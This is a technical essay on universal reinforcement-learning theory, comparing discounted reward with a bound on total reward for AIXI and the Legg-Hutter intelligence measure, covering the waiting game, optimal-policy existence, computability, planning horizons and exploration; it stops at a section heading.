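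Enforcing the looser bound takes much more work. If the set of percepts is finite and all probabilities are rational, a routine can calculate the highest expected total reward that any policy could get in the first n cycles, and allow the rewards of cycle n only if that total is at most 1. This calculation requires examining the whole tree of possible histories up to cycle n.

The list still includes programs that stop producing percepts at some point. Wyeth and Hutter argue that reading the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next is as natural as reading it as a chance of death. One common proposal is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The strict bound still holds after rescaling, because rescaling creates no new histories, but the looser bound may fail. If the game that gives a reward of 0.05 per cycle represents its random end by missing probability,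 rescaling removes the end, and the game gives that reward every cycle forever.

Capping is very different from translating. If an environment gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, capping it leaves only the reward in cycle 1. In the capped coin game, the player earns the full dollar for the first right guess and nothing for later ones. The capped series of chess games rewards only the first win, whereas translating the series would keep a reward for every win but make the rewards for later wins smaller.

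### A practical test of intelligence

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had to deal with these problems when they turned the measure into a test that a computer can run, which they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. The test draws random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random numbers. Each program is the environment for one trial, and the agent's score is its average result over many programs. Short programs come up more often, so simple environments count for more in the score, and the test doesn't need to calculate their complexity.

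Some programs never finish computing a percept, and the test can't always identify them in advance. Legg and Veness therefore allowed 1,000 computation steps per cycle and discarded any program that needed more. About 90 percent of programs stayed within the limit.

Legg and Veness gave up the bound on total reward because they could not tell whether a program would respect it. They then considered geometric discounting, which requires a limit only on each individual reward and lets the tester end a trial once little weight is left. But it gives the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has probably learned the most, so it wastes computing time if the aim is to study long-term learning. In a trial of 100,000 equally weighted cycles, half the weight falls after cycle 50,000. A trial with a geometric discount and the same halfway point would have to run for about 332,000 cycles before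 only 1 percent of the weight was left. They chose undiscounted trials of a fixed length, with each reward between −100 and 100.

A test could cap each program's total reward without knowing which programs obey the bound, although negative rewards would make the total harder to track. But a program that gives high rewards in every cycle would soon reach the cap, and the rest of the trial would provide little information about how the agent learns.

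For a finite lifetime, the translation divides the rewards of a fixed-length trial by its length, so each cycle up to the last has the same weight. The test therefore uses a single temporal preference, whereas the original measure includes all computable ones, and the tester has to choose the trial length.

This choice affected the results. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the best agent was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, followed by three versions of Q-learning (a standard learning method) and a simple agent that only tracks the average reward for each action. All of them scored lower in shorter trials. MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly, while the others kept their order. Legg and Veness tried to modify MC-AIXI to score as well in shorter trials, but their first attempts failed. They also tried discounting, and the results were consistent with those of shorter undiscounted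 trials.

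## Does an optimal policy exist under each choice?

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward, whether or not rewards are discounted. With any discount sequence, an optimal policy exists in every environment with bounded per-cycle rewards and finitely many actions and percepts. A bound on total reward does not guarantee an optimal policy, because in some reward-summable environments every policy has a lower expected undiscounted sum than some other policy.

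### The waiting game

In each cycle of the waiting game, the agent either waits, which earns nothing, or stops. If it first stops in cycle t, it gets a reward of 1 − 1/t and nothing afterwards, so it gets 0 in cycle 1, 1/2 in cycle 2, 0.9 in cycle 10 and 0.99 in cycle 100. The earlier waiting environment is the same game without the first cycle, where stopping earns nothing. The total reward is always below 1, so the game is reward-summable.

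An agent that stops in cycle t earns 1 − 1/t, so it would always earn 1/(t(t + 1)) more by stopping one cycle later. If it never stops, it earns 0. A randomised policy that stops in cycle t with probability qₜ has an expected reward of Σ qₜ(1 − 1/t), which is less than 1 because the probabilities add up to at most 1. Policies can get as close to 1 as we like, but none reaches it, so no policy is optimal.

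In cycle t, the agent can stop and receive a reward of 1 − 1/t, or wait and still be able to get more later. If it always chooses the action with the higher upper limit on reward, it waits in every cycle and gets nothing, which is the worst possible result. The upper limit on what it can still get stays at 1 after each wait.

The game also works with just two reward values, 0 and 1, instead of infinitely many. Suppose that stopping in cycle t gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 1/t, and otherwise 0. Every policy has the same expected reward as before, and the total still never exceeds 1.

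*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) calls such cases procrastination paradoxes, in which an agent keeps pursuing a reward larger than any it can get in finite time. In one of its examples, the agent always gives up its winnings and pays a fee to replay a gamble with an infinite expected payout. An agent can also procrastinate when the stakes are finite, as in the waiting game.

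### Immortal agents are lazy

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's 2000 paper introducing AIXI, tries to define an agent with an endless life. In each cycle, this agent takes an action that is best for arbitrarily long finite lifetimes. Such an action always exists because the agent has only finitely many to choose from. But the paper warns that the agent can fail even if it knows its environment.

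In Hutter's example, an agent that has worked for √l days in a row can take l days of holiday, and only the holidays bring reward. If the agent lives for 110 days, it does best by working for 10 days and then resting for 100. Alternating 2 days of work with 4 days of rest would give it only 72 days of holiday. The longer its life, the longer it should work first, so with an endless life it works forever. In his 2005 book, Hutter sums this up with the remark that immortal agents are lazy, although the agent in this example never stops working.

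The holidays can add up to any total, so this example is not reward-summable. In 2006 Hutter replaced them with a single reward of (k − 1)/k for an agent that first switches actions in cycle k, which is the waiting game. He used it to criticise undiscounted reward over an endless life, and Lattimore and Hutter later used nearly the same game to show that changing plans can do harm.

Wyeth and Hutter's more basic conclusion is that the game has no optimal policy, which they present as a caution to anyone who wants to give AIXI a goal other than discounted reward. The caution applies equally to Legg and Hutter's plain sum of rewards.

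### How discounting ends the wait

Suppose a discounting agent enters the game in cycle s of its life, and stopping in the game's jth cycle earns 1 − 1/j. By the earlier calculation, an agent with geometric weights waits one more cycle as long as j < 1/√(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 this bound is about 4.5, so the agent waits for four cycles and stops in the fifth, for a reward of 0.8. The condition does not depend on s, so the agent waits equally long whatever its age when it enters the game.

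With quadratic weights, the condition is 2j² < s + j + 1. For a game that starts in cycle 100, this holds for j = 7 (98 < 108) but not for j = 8 (128 > 109). The agent therefore stops in the eighth cycle and gets 0.875.

| Weights | Game starts in cycle 1 | In cycle 100 | In cycle 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | stops in 5th cycle, gets 0.80 | 5th, 0.80 | 5th, 0.80 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 32nd, 0.97 | 32nd, 0.97 | 32nd, 0.97 |
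| Quadratic | 2nd, 0.50 | 8th, 0.88 | 71st, 0.99 |
| None | no best cycle | no best cycle | no best cycle |

Every other discount sequence also gives the agent a best time to stop. The weights tend to 0, so the discounted value of stopping also tends to 0 as the stopping time gets later, and only finitely many cycles could give the maximum value.

### Why discounting guarantees a maximum

The same reasoning works in general. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists by treating policies as points in a space, where two policies are close if they agree on all histories up to a late cycle.

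The set of policies is compact, meaning that every infinite list of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many ways to act in the first cycle, so infinitely many policies on the list act the same way in that cycle. Infinitely many of those also agree in the second cycle, and so on. These shared choices define a limit policy, and for every n, some policies on the list agree with it for the first n cycles.

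The other fact is that discounted value is continuous, meaning that policies that agree for long enough have close values. If two policies agree for the first n cycles, their normalised values differ by at most Γₙ₊₁/Γ₁, the share of the total discount weight that falls after cycle n. At γ = 0.95, the values of two policies that agree for 90 cycles differ by at most 1 percent.

Consider a convergent sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. For any n, the limit policy agrees for the first n cycles with all policies far enough along the sequence, so its value differs from theirs by at most Γₙ₊₁/Γ₁. This bound tends to 0 as n grows, so the limit policy attains the supremum and is optimal.

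Without weights, the second fact fails. In the waiting game, "stop in cycle 1,000" and "never stop" agree for 999 cycles, yet their values are 0.999 and 0. As t grows, "stop in cycle t" converges to "never stop", but its value approaches 1 rather than 0. Summable weights prevent this by making late cycles negligible for all policies at once. A bound on total reward does not, because an agent can still postpone nearly all of the reward to an arbitrarily late cycle.

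Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper also applies the theorem to undiscounted rewards, provided that the expected future reward under each policy tends to 0. This condition is too weak, because the waiting game satisfies it but has no optimal policy. An agent in that game receives nothing after it stops, and an agent that never stops never receives any reward. The proof requires a single cut-off that works for all policies, but the condition allows a different one for each. The theorem still holds for every discount sequence.

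The game is also a counterexample to the undiscounted case of their other existence theorem, which covers agents that treat their future choices as moves by other players. Suppose the agent counts all rewards equally and plans to stop in certain cycles if it is still playing. If there are infinitely many such cycles, the agent would do better in any of them by waiting for the next. If there are finitely many or none, then in some later cycle the agent would have no planned stops left and would do better by stopping than by continuing and getting nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to deviate from any plan in some cycle, so no equilibrium exists.

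### Does any policy maximise universal intelligence?

The universal intelligence measure adds up an agent's undiscounted values over all computable reward-summable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Legg and Hutter claimed in 2007 that AIXI has the highest possible score, which assumes that some policy reaches that score. Legg's correction, which replaces AIXI with a version that does not discount, makes the same assumption. Later, Legg and Veness called AIXI the most intelligent agent under the measure, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) stated that it achieves the highest score "per definition". But if no policy is best, defining an agent as the best policy does not specify an agent.

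The waiting game doesn't refute the claim by itself, because it is only one environment among infinitely many, and others can give the agent a reason to stop. Suppose the agent thinks the offer may expire, and that the chance it is still open in cycle t is 0.9 + 0.1/√t. Planning to stop in cycle t is then worth

(1 − 1/t) · (0.9 + 0.1/√t).

This is highest at t = 330, where it is about 0.903, and then falls toward 0.9. If the chance is 0.9 + 0.1/t² instead, the value keeps rising with t, so there is again no best cycle. The first case has a best cycle because the risk that the offer will expire after cycle t shrinks more slowly than 1/t, which is the most the agent could still gain by waiting.

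In the universal mixture this risk shrinks very slowly. Adding a deadline in cycle n to the game takes only about K(n) more bits. Each of the t numbers between t and 2t takes at most about log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t bits to describe, so these deadlines have a combined weight of at least roughly 1/(log₂ t)², up to a constant. For large t this is far greater than 1/t. If the mixture contained only the waiting game and its versions with deadlines, the agent would therefore have a best time to stop.

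However, the full mixture also contains environments that reward patience, such as versions in which the offer improves at some late date. The argument does not show whether these outweigh the environments that reward acting sooner, and the answer might depend on the choice of universal machine. No published work appears to prove that a policy reaches the highest undiscounted score, or that none does. This part of the theory seems unsettled, although Genewein and colleagues describe universal AI as the theoretically well understood endpoint of machine intelligence.

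*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* defines the intelligence measure with discounted values. The mixture of environments is then itself an environment with bounded reward in each cycle, so AIXI attains the maximum and is an optimal policy.

### Three repairs

When no optimal policy exists, the simplest repair is to accept a nearly optimal one. The values of all policies have a least upper bound (the supremum) even if no policy reaches it, and for every ε > 0 some policy comes within ε of it. In the waiting game, stopping in the first cycle t with 1/t ≤ ε achieves this. The universal intelligence measure also has a supremum, so we can still say how far an agent falls short of it.

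But someone has to choose ε, which determines how long the agent waits in this game. An agent with ε = 0.2 can stop in the fifth cycle, just like an agent with γ = 0.95. The agent must also commit to a whole plan. If it only checks in each cycle that its next action leaves it within ε of the supremum, it can wait forever, because waiting always passes.

We could instead exclude the waiting game by admitting a reward-summable environment only if, for every ε > 0, there is a cycle after which no policy can expect more than ε in further reward. Because the same bound applies to every policy, value is continuous in the policy, so each admitted environment has an optimal policy. No single cut-off cycle works for all admitted environments.

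A mixture of admitted environments also satisfies the bound. For any ε, finitely many of the environments have all but ε/2 of the total weight. After the latest of their cut-offs for ε/2, any policy's expected reward from the mixture is at most ε/2 from these environments and at most ε/2 from the rest, so at most ε in total. Some policy therefore maximises the universal intelligence measure over this narrower class.

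The slide and the alternating-action environment pass this test. So does the game that gives a reward of 0.05 per cycle with a 5 percent chance of ending each time, if we bound only the expected total. The environment where an agent can claim a prize of 1 in any cycle fails, although the optimal policy is obviously to claim the prize at once. The bound is therefore sufficient for an optimal policy but not necessary, and it excludes some environments that have one as well as the waiting game, which does not.

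Wyeth and Hutter restrict the agent's goal. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history, and require it to be continuous. That is, as a history unfolds, the highest and lowest utilities among its possible continuations must approach the same number. Discounted reward is continuous because the remaining weight limits how much any continuation can change the total. The total reward in the waiting game is not continuous, because even after a million cycles of waiting, the possible totals still range from 0 to nearly 1.

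Wyeth and Hutter show that a version of AIXI has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function, even one that isn't a sum of rewards. For example, the function could give 1/n if the agent first wins at chess in its nth game, and 0 if it never wins. If it instead gave 1 for the first win whenever it came, it would not be continuous. Continuity is thus also a kind of impatience, because very late events can make only a small difference to the agent's utility.

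### How well a computer can approximate the optimal agent

Even where an optimal policy exists, it may not be computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not computable for any universal machine. If it were, we could write an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. This environment would be computable, so it would have some positive weight w in the mixture. As AIXI acted in it and learned that its own policy earns nothing, the value it expects would fall toward 0. But it could always expect at least w by deviating, so it would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

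Leike and Hutter then ask whether a computer can approximate AIXI. A function is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has. AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter originally defined it, is not even limit computable. One reason is that to choose between two actions, the agent must know whether their values are exactly equal, and ever better estimates may never show this. Another is that the original definition counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever, so AIXI would choose an action that earns 0.01 and continues forever with no further reward over one that earns 1 and ends the interaction.

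Leike and Hutter avoid the first problem by accepting a near-optimal policy, and the second by using the recursive formula for value, which also counts rewards in histories that end. They obtain a limit-computable, near-optimal version of AIXI with an infinite horizon.

Leike and Hutter prove that if the agent already knows its environment, a near-optimal policy is fully computable, provided that the environment and the discount are computable and percepts never stop. Because of the discount, the agent only has to look as far ahead as its effective horizon for the fraction ε/2. The calculation may be enormous, but it is finite, and the agent knows in advance how far ahead to look. For ε = 0.02, this is 90 cycles at γ = 0.95 and, with quadratic weights, 9,900 cycles at age 100.

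But small errors can add up. An agent with γ = 0.95 that gives up a fraction δ of the remaining value in every cycle can lose up to δ/(1 − γ), or 20δ, in total. To keep the total loss below ε, it can halve δ each cycle. Leike and Hutter note that shrinking δ at any computable rate doesn't make the policy harder to compute.

A bound on total reward provides no such cut-off. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1/2 now, which ends the game, or decline. If it declines, the environment runs a program p for one step per cycle and gives a reward of 1 if p halts. The total never exceeds 1, and an optimal policy exists for every p. The agent should decline if p halts and take the 1/2 otherwise, and the wrong choice gives 1/2 less reward. A policy within 0.2 of the optimum must decline with a probability of at least 0.6 if p halts and at most 0.4 if it doesn't, so an algorithm that found such a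 policy for every p would solve the halting problem. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 is worth more than 1/2 only if it comes within 13 cycles, so the agent can run p for 13 steps and then decide.

The undiscounted agent can still approximate the optimal value from below. Because no reward is negative, the value of the best plan found never falls as the agent looks further ahead, and it rises toward the supremum. But the agent can't tell how far its estimate is from the supremum. In the example, its estimate for declining is 0 until p halts and 1 from then on. If p never halts, the agent could run it forever without learning that 0 is correct.

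For AIXI, the cut-off removes only the error from ignoring distant rewards. The agent must still estimate the weights of the environments, and no algorithm can compute how accurate those estimates are at any given time. The cut-off also requires that both the discount weights and the sum of the remaining weights be computable. The universal discount doesn't meet this requirement. An optimal policy still exists under it, but the agent cannot calculate how far ahead it needs to look.

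## How far ahead does an agent plan when only total reward is bounded?

An agent that adds up its rewards without weights counts a reward of 0.1 as 0.1 whether it comes in the next cycle or a billion cycles from now. The formula for value therefore doesn't set how far ahead the agent needs to look. That depends on when the environment gives rewards, which differs from one environment to the next.

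### Horizons that belong to environments

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* measures a discounting agent's horizon by the half-weight point. We can apply the same idea to the rewards themselves. Let Rₜ be the most reward any agent could still collect from cycle t onwards. The environment's horizon in cycle t is the smallest number of cycles k for which Rₜ₊ₖ/Rₜ is at most ε.

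In an environment that gives a reward of up to 2^(−k) in cycle k, such as the alternating-action environment, the maximum rewards from cycle t onwards add up to 2^(−t) + 2^(−t−1) + … = 2 · 2^(−t). Half of this total comes from cycle t itself, so an agent of any age that looks 7 cycles ahead covers 99 percent of the reward that is left. Other reward schedules, all with a total of at most 1, give very different horizons. The table lists these horizons, measured from cycle 10.

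| Most the environment pays in cycle k | Cycles until half of the rest is gone | Cycles until 99 percent is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−k) | 1 | 7 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 10 | 990 |
| 1/100 up to cycle 100, then 0 | 46 | 91 |
| 1 in cycle 1,000, otherwise 0 | 991 | 991 |

An agent with γ = 0.95 gives half its weight to rewards in the next 14 cycles in all four environments. An agent that maximizes the plain sum of rewards has no built-in limit, so how far ahead it plans depends on the environment.

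*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the set of environments with summable rewards restrictive and gives environments with an absorbing state as an example. The agent can't leave this state, it gives no reward, and every policy eventually reaches it. A single game of chess that must eventually end is like this, and its horizon is the length of the game. The same work describes another formulation, in which a process outside the agent calculates a horizon that depends on the state. The plain sum has a similar effect without a separate process, because the rewards already indicate when the task is over.

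Hutter had used part of this idea earlier. He favoured the universal discount, the most far-sighted one he considered, partly because an environment could then reproduce the effect of any steeper discount by giving rewards that shrink at the steeper rate. An environment can't offset a steep discount for long, because that would require rewards that grow past the limit on each reward. Summing rewards without any weights allows the widest range of discounts to be reproduced through the environment's rewards.

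### The playground slide

In Legg and Hutter's playground slide, an agent needs to look exactly two cycles ahead. At the bottom of the slide in cycle k, resting earns 2^(−k−4) and climbing earns nothing, so an agent that maximises only its next reward always rests. Over two cycles the options are:

- resting twice, which earns 2^(−k−4) + 2^(−k−5), or about 0.09 · 2^(−k);
- resting and then climbing, which earns about 0.06 · 2^(−k);
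- climbing and then sliding, which earns 2^(−k−1), or 0.5 · 2^(−k).

An agent that compares these totals climbs, and looking further ahead would not change its choice. Always climbing earns (2/3) · 2^(−k) from cycle k onwards, while resting once before starting to climb earns only about 0.40 · 2^(−k). Legg and Hutter use the slide to introduce a simple learner that usually picks the action with the highest estimated reward over the next two cycles. Their earlier learners, which estimate just the next reward, climb only when they act at random.

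The two-cycle lookahead depends on the height of the slide and on the payment schedule. Suppose the climb takes 3 cycles instead of 1. An agent that always climbs then slides in cycles 4, 8, 12 and so on, for a total reward of 1/16 + 1/256 + … = 1/15. Always resting still gives 1/16, so climbing is slightly better, and the agent has to look 4 cycles ahead to see this. If the climb takes 4 cycles, always climbing gives only 1/31, so the best policy is to rest.

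Suppose the rewards stay the same size for 100 cycles, at 1/100 for a slide and 1/1,600 for a rest, and then stop. Sixteen rests earn as much as one slide, so early in its life the agent should climb even if this takes 14 cycles. It must look 15 cycles ahead to find that out. In the original game, the agent doesn't need to look far ahead because the rewards halve.

The environment's horizon is only an upper limit on the foresight an agent needs. If an agent can claim a prize of 1 in any cycle, Rₜ stays at 1 until the prize is claimed, so the horizon is infinite. But the agent only needs to look one cycle ahead to see that claiming now is best. In the waiting game the horizon is also infinite, but no amount of foresight helps, because waiting always looks better than stopping.

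### Prizes that come late

Let Dₙ be the environment that gives a reward of 1 in cycle n if the agent's first action was a, and no other reward. In Dₙ, an agent that looks fewer than n cycles ahead has no reason to choose a. A universal agent that doesn't discount has to consider Dₙ for every n, and the question is whether it can safely ignore those where the reward comes very late.

Each Dₙ has a starting weight of at least 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, because a program for it needs only the number n and a short fixed part. Suppose someone proposes a computable function g that falls steadily towards 0, and claims that the environments with prizes after cycle t have a combined weight of at most g(t). We can show that this claim fails for every sufficiently large t:

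1. For each whole number j, let nⱼ be the first cycle in which g is at most 2^(−j). A program can find nⱼ from j by computing g cycle by cycle. Since j takes at most about 2 log₂ j bits to describe, the environment with a prize in cycle nⱼ has a weight of at least C/j², where C is a constant that depends on g.
2. Take any late cycle t, and let j be the smallest whole number for which 2^(−j) is less than g(t). Then g(t) is at most 2 · 2^(−j).
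3. Because g hasn't yet fallen to 2^(−j) in cycle t, the cycle nⱼ comes after t. The combined weight of the prizes after t is therefore at least C/j².
4. As t grows, so does j, and C/j² is eventually much greater than 2 · 2^(−j).

The function 1/log₂ t, for example, falls so slowly that it reaches 2^(−20), about a millionth, only in cycle 2^(2²⁰), a number with 315,653 digits. But this cycle is easy to describe, and a prize there has a weight of at least C/400.

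The combined weight of late prizes therefore shrinks more slowly than any computable function that falls steadily to 0. No algorithm can take a tolerance ε and return a cycle after which all the remaining prizes together weigh less than ε, because we could use it to build a computable function that falls steadily to 0 and never drops below the combined weight. A similar argument shows that the universal discount has no computable horizon. If a discount and its remaining weight are computable, we can compute a cut-off from the discount alone, whatever the mixture contains.

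The agent still cares less about late prizes than about early ones. Most numbers near n take about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits to describe, so a prize in a typical cycle near n has a weight of roughly 1/(n (log₂ n)²). The total weight of all prizes after cycle t is then roughly proportional to 1/log₂ t. By this estimate, the prizes after cycle one million have half the total weight of those after cycle 1,000. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, the remaining weight shrinks by a factor of about 10^22,254 between the same two cycles.

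An agent that doesn't discount thus starts with something close to the universal discount in effect, because later prizes usually take more bits to describe. This applies only to prizes it is unsure about. If the agent knows that it can have either a prize of 0.1 now or a prize of 1 in cycle n, it waits for the larger prize however large n is.

The agent also has to look further ahead the longer it waits. Suppose it has chosen a, considers only the environments Dₙ, and has reached cycle 1,000 without a prize. This rules out the environments with earlier prizes, and by the same estimate, about half of the remaining weight is on environments with prizes after cycle one million. If the agent reaches cycle one million without a prize, the halfway point moves to cycle one trillion.

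### The reward that is left

If the total reward can't exceed 1, every reward the agent receives reduces how much it can receive later. This can change which risks the agent takes.

Suppose an agent receives 2^(−(k+1)) in cycle k, whatever it does. These rewards add up to 1/2, and 2^(−t) is still to come at the start of cycle t. The agent gets one offer to swap its remaining rewards for a 0.001 chance of a single prize of 1/2. The total can't exceed 1, so this environment is reward-summable. The offer has an expected value of 0.0005 whenever it comes. The agent refuses it in cycle 10, when the remaining rewards are worth 2^(−10), or about 0.00098, but accepts it in cycle 11, when they are worth about 0.00049.

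In cycle 1 the agent already plans to refuse the offer in cycle 10 and accept it in cycle 11, and it carries out this plan without changing it.

If a geometric agent with γ = 0.95 gets the same offer and its stream gives a constant reward c per cycle, the rest of the stream is always worth c/(1 − γ), or 20c, measured from the current cycle. The agent refuses the offer if c is more than 0.000025 and accepts it if c is less, whether the offer comes in cycle 10, cycle 11 or cycle 10,000.

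The difference comes from the rewards, not the discounting. If the geometric agent had the halving stream, it would value the rest of the stream at about 0.95 · 2^(−t), and it too would refuse in cycle 10 and accept in cycle 11. But geometric discounting also allows streams that give the same positive reward forever, which a bound on total reward rules out.

The agent accepts the gamble only because the environment holds half of the total reward in reserve. If the stream gave a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k, it would use up the full total of 1. The rest of the stream would then equal all the reward the environment could still give, so a 0.001 chance of a prize would be worth at most a thousandth of the rest of the stream, and the agent would refuse at every age. It would also refuse if only the expected total had to stay at or below 1, because an offer worth more than the rest of the stream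 would push the expected total above 1.

A universal agent may gamble on the reserve even if nobody makes it an offer. Suppose that only in cycle t, the agent can press a button that ends its halving stream. Its simplest hypothesis is that no reward follows. A second hypothesis, which takes 30 more bits to describe, is that pressing the button brings a prize of 1/2. Both predict the same rewards until the agent presses the button, so experience never changes the ratio of their weights, and the second stays about a billion times less likely. Pressing the button is therefore worth about 2^(−31), while the rest of the stream is worth 2^(−t). If these are the only two hypotheses, the agent presses the button if its one chance comes in cycle 32 or later, but not earlier. A geometric agent with γ = 0.95 and a constant reward of 0.1 per cycle would compare the same chance with a stream worth 2,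 so it would never press the button.

Once the agent has received the full reward of 1, every reward-summable environment consistent with the history must give 0 reward from then on. Every policy then has an expected future reward of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that the definition of AIXI does not specify how to choose between equally good actions, so the theory does not determine what the agent does next. The horizon is also undefined at this point, because Rₜ is 0 and the ratio that defines the horizon would be 0/0.

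If a supervisor then gives the agent another reward, the theory breaks down, because the mixture gives this percept a probability of 0 and Bayes' rule would have to divide by 0. This need not happen under the looser bound on the expected total, because a lucky agent can still receive a total of more than 1.

### The universal machine as a temporal preference

Legg and Hutter say that the bound needs no external parameter, but the trade-off between early and late rewards depends on the universal machine that defines K. One extra bit in K was enough to reverse the earlier ranking of two agents, and a machine built for the purpose can change K by far more than one bit.

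Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 immediately if the agent's first action is a, and another gives a reward of 1 in cycle one billion if the first action is b. From any universal machine, we can build a new one that runs the first environment if it reads a 0, and runs the rest of the program on the old machine if it reads a 1. The first environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most 1/2. Action a is therefore worth at least 1/2. Action b is worth less, because some of the other environments give no reward for it, so the agent takes a. If we reserve the 0 for the second environment instead, the agent chooses b by the same reasoning and gives up the immediate reward for the distant one. Neither agent discounts, and both consider the same environments.

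*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves a general version of this step. If you multiply any universal mixture by a positive fraction and give the remaining weight to any environment in the class, the result is still a universal mixture. The paper deals with agents that discount, and with rewards bounded only in each cycle. But this step doesn't depend on discounting, and a mixture of reward-summable environments is also reward-summable, so the step applies to the undiscounted sum of rewards too if the class includes environments that may stop producing percepts, as the paper's class does.

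In this way we can hide a whole discount sequence in the choice of machine. Take the ordinary mixture of per-cycle bounded environments and multiply the reward of each cycle t by (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), so that the total never exceeds 1. Give this environment 1,023/1,024 of the weight and the usual reward-summable mixture the remaining 1/1,024. An agent that adds up its rewards without discounting then maximises

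(1,023/1,024) · V₁ + (1/1,024) · V₂,

where V₁ is the normalised value of its policy under geometric discounting and V₂ is its undiscounted value under the usual mixture. Since V₂ lies between 0 and 1, a policy that maximises this sum has a V₁ within 1/1,023 of the highest possible. At the start of its life, the agent plans almost exactly like a geometric agent with the factor γ.

Experience can correct such a bias, because the agent shifts weight to other environments if its rewards don't shrink as this mixture predicts. But another construction in the paper, the dogmatic prior, can prevent the agent from getting the experience it needs. For an arbitrary computable policy, this prior assigns a large weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. As long as the agent follows the policy,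 its observations can't distinguish this environment from the ordinary mixture. The paper proves that following the policy remains the only optimal choice while the policy's expected future value is above a chosen threshold ε. The policy could be to always take the reward that is available soonest.

For the plain sum, the threshold depends on how much reward is left. The ordinary mixture keeps a share of ε/(1 + ε) of the agent's belief, and after a deviation it can give at most u, the reward still available under the total bound of 1. Deviating is therefore worth less than εu, so the agent obeys as long as it expects more than εu from obeying. Suppose ε is one millionth and the agent expects only the halving stream that adds up to 1/2. Then u stays slightly above 1/2, and the rest of the stream falls below εu in cycle 21. From then on the threat no longer guarantees obedience. If the stream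 instead adds up to 1, the reward the agent expects shrinks in step with u, and the threat guarantees obedience in every cycle.

Legg and Hutter's proposal to allow only simple machines rules out some biased ones, but a machine need not be complicated to bias an agent towards early rewards. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, programs for the ordinary machine need only about −log₂ ε more bits on the dogmatic one, or about 20 bits when the threshold ε is one millionth. Translating programs from the dogmatic machine to the ordinary one mainly adds a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and a policy like "take the soonest reward" may be short. Even a small change in program length can matter, since moving a prize from a typical cycle near 1,000 to one near a million adds only about 10 bits to its description.

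Nobody has found a universal machine that is clearly the natural choice. Markus Müller tried to identify one by considering how briefly each machine can simulate the others, but the stable set of probabilities over machines that he looked for does not exist. Legg and Veness say that there is no canonical universal machine, and give examples of how the choice affects a test of intelligence. A machine that resembles the programming language Lisp gives more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one that resembles Prolog gives more weight to environments with logical rules. Similarly, a machine with a built-in instruction to halve the reward in every cycle would give more weight to environments with early rewards, and one with a built-in timer would give more weight to environments with late prizes.

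The claim that no parameter is left is therefore too strong. The plain-sum agent still needs a universal machine, although it doesn't also need a discount sequence, as a discounting universal agent does. The choice of machine now determines both the agent's prior and how far ahead it plans. A designer who chooses γ = 0.95 knows that 99 percent of the weight lies in the next 90 cycles, but one who chooses only a machine can't in general calculate the corresponding number, because K is incomputable.

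A discount also limits how much harm a badly chosen universal machine can do. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* points out that an agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at predicting sequences on any universal machine, because threats of later punishment can't affect it. Under the plain sum, they can, since a threat or promise about a very distant cycle counts in full. The bound alone guarantees neither foresight nor myopia, so a designer who relies on it can end up with an agent that takes the first reward it sees or one that waits a billion cycles.

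## How does the choice affect exploration and learning?

An agent explores when it takes an action for what it might learn. How much it explores, and so what it can learn, depends on how it weighs future reward against immediate reward.

### When a trial is worth its cost

Suppose a known option pays 0.9 in every cycle forever. An untried option pays 1 in every cycle with probability p, and otherwise always pays 0, so a single trial is enough to find out which. If the trial pays 1, the agent keeps the new option, which has a normalised value of 1. If it pays 0, the agent has lost one cycle and goes back to the known option. Let q be the share of the remaining weight that is left after that cycle. The trial is better than never trying if

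p + (1 − p) · 0.9q > 0.9, or p > 0.9(1 − q)/(1 − 0.9q).

With geometric weights, q is γ. With the quadratic weights 1/(k(k+1)), whose horizon grows with the agent's age, q is k/(k+1) and the threshold simplifies to 9/(k + 10).

| How the agent weighs rewards | q | A trial is worth it if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.083 |
| Quadratic, cycle 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
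| Quadratic, cycle 100 | 0.990 | 0.082 |
| Quadratic, cycle 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| Plain sum, all rewards halve each cycle | 0.5 | 0.82 |

In the last row the agent doesn't discount, but the environment halves the reward from both options every cycle, so half of the remaining reward is gone after the trial. Under a bound on total reward, the environment's reward schedule therefore determines how much reward the agent gives up by exploring.

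A universal agent may give a promising possibility a very low probability. If that probability is 2^(−20), about one in a million, an agent with geometric discounting tests the possibility only if γ is above roughly 0.9999999. An agent with quadratic weights finds it worth testing after about 9.4 million cycles.

### How a Bayes-optimal agent gets stuck

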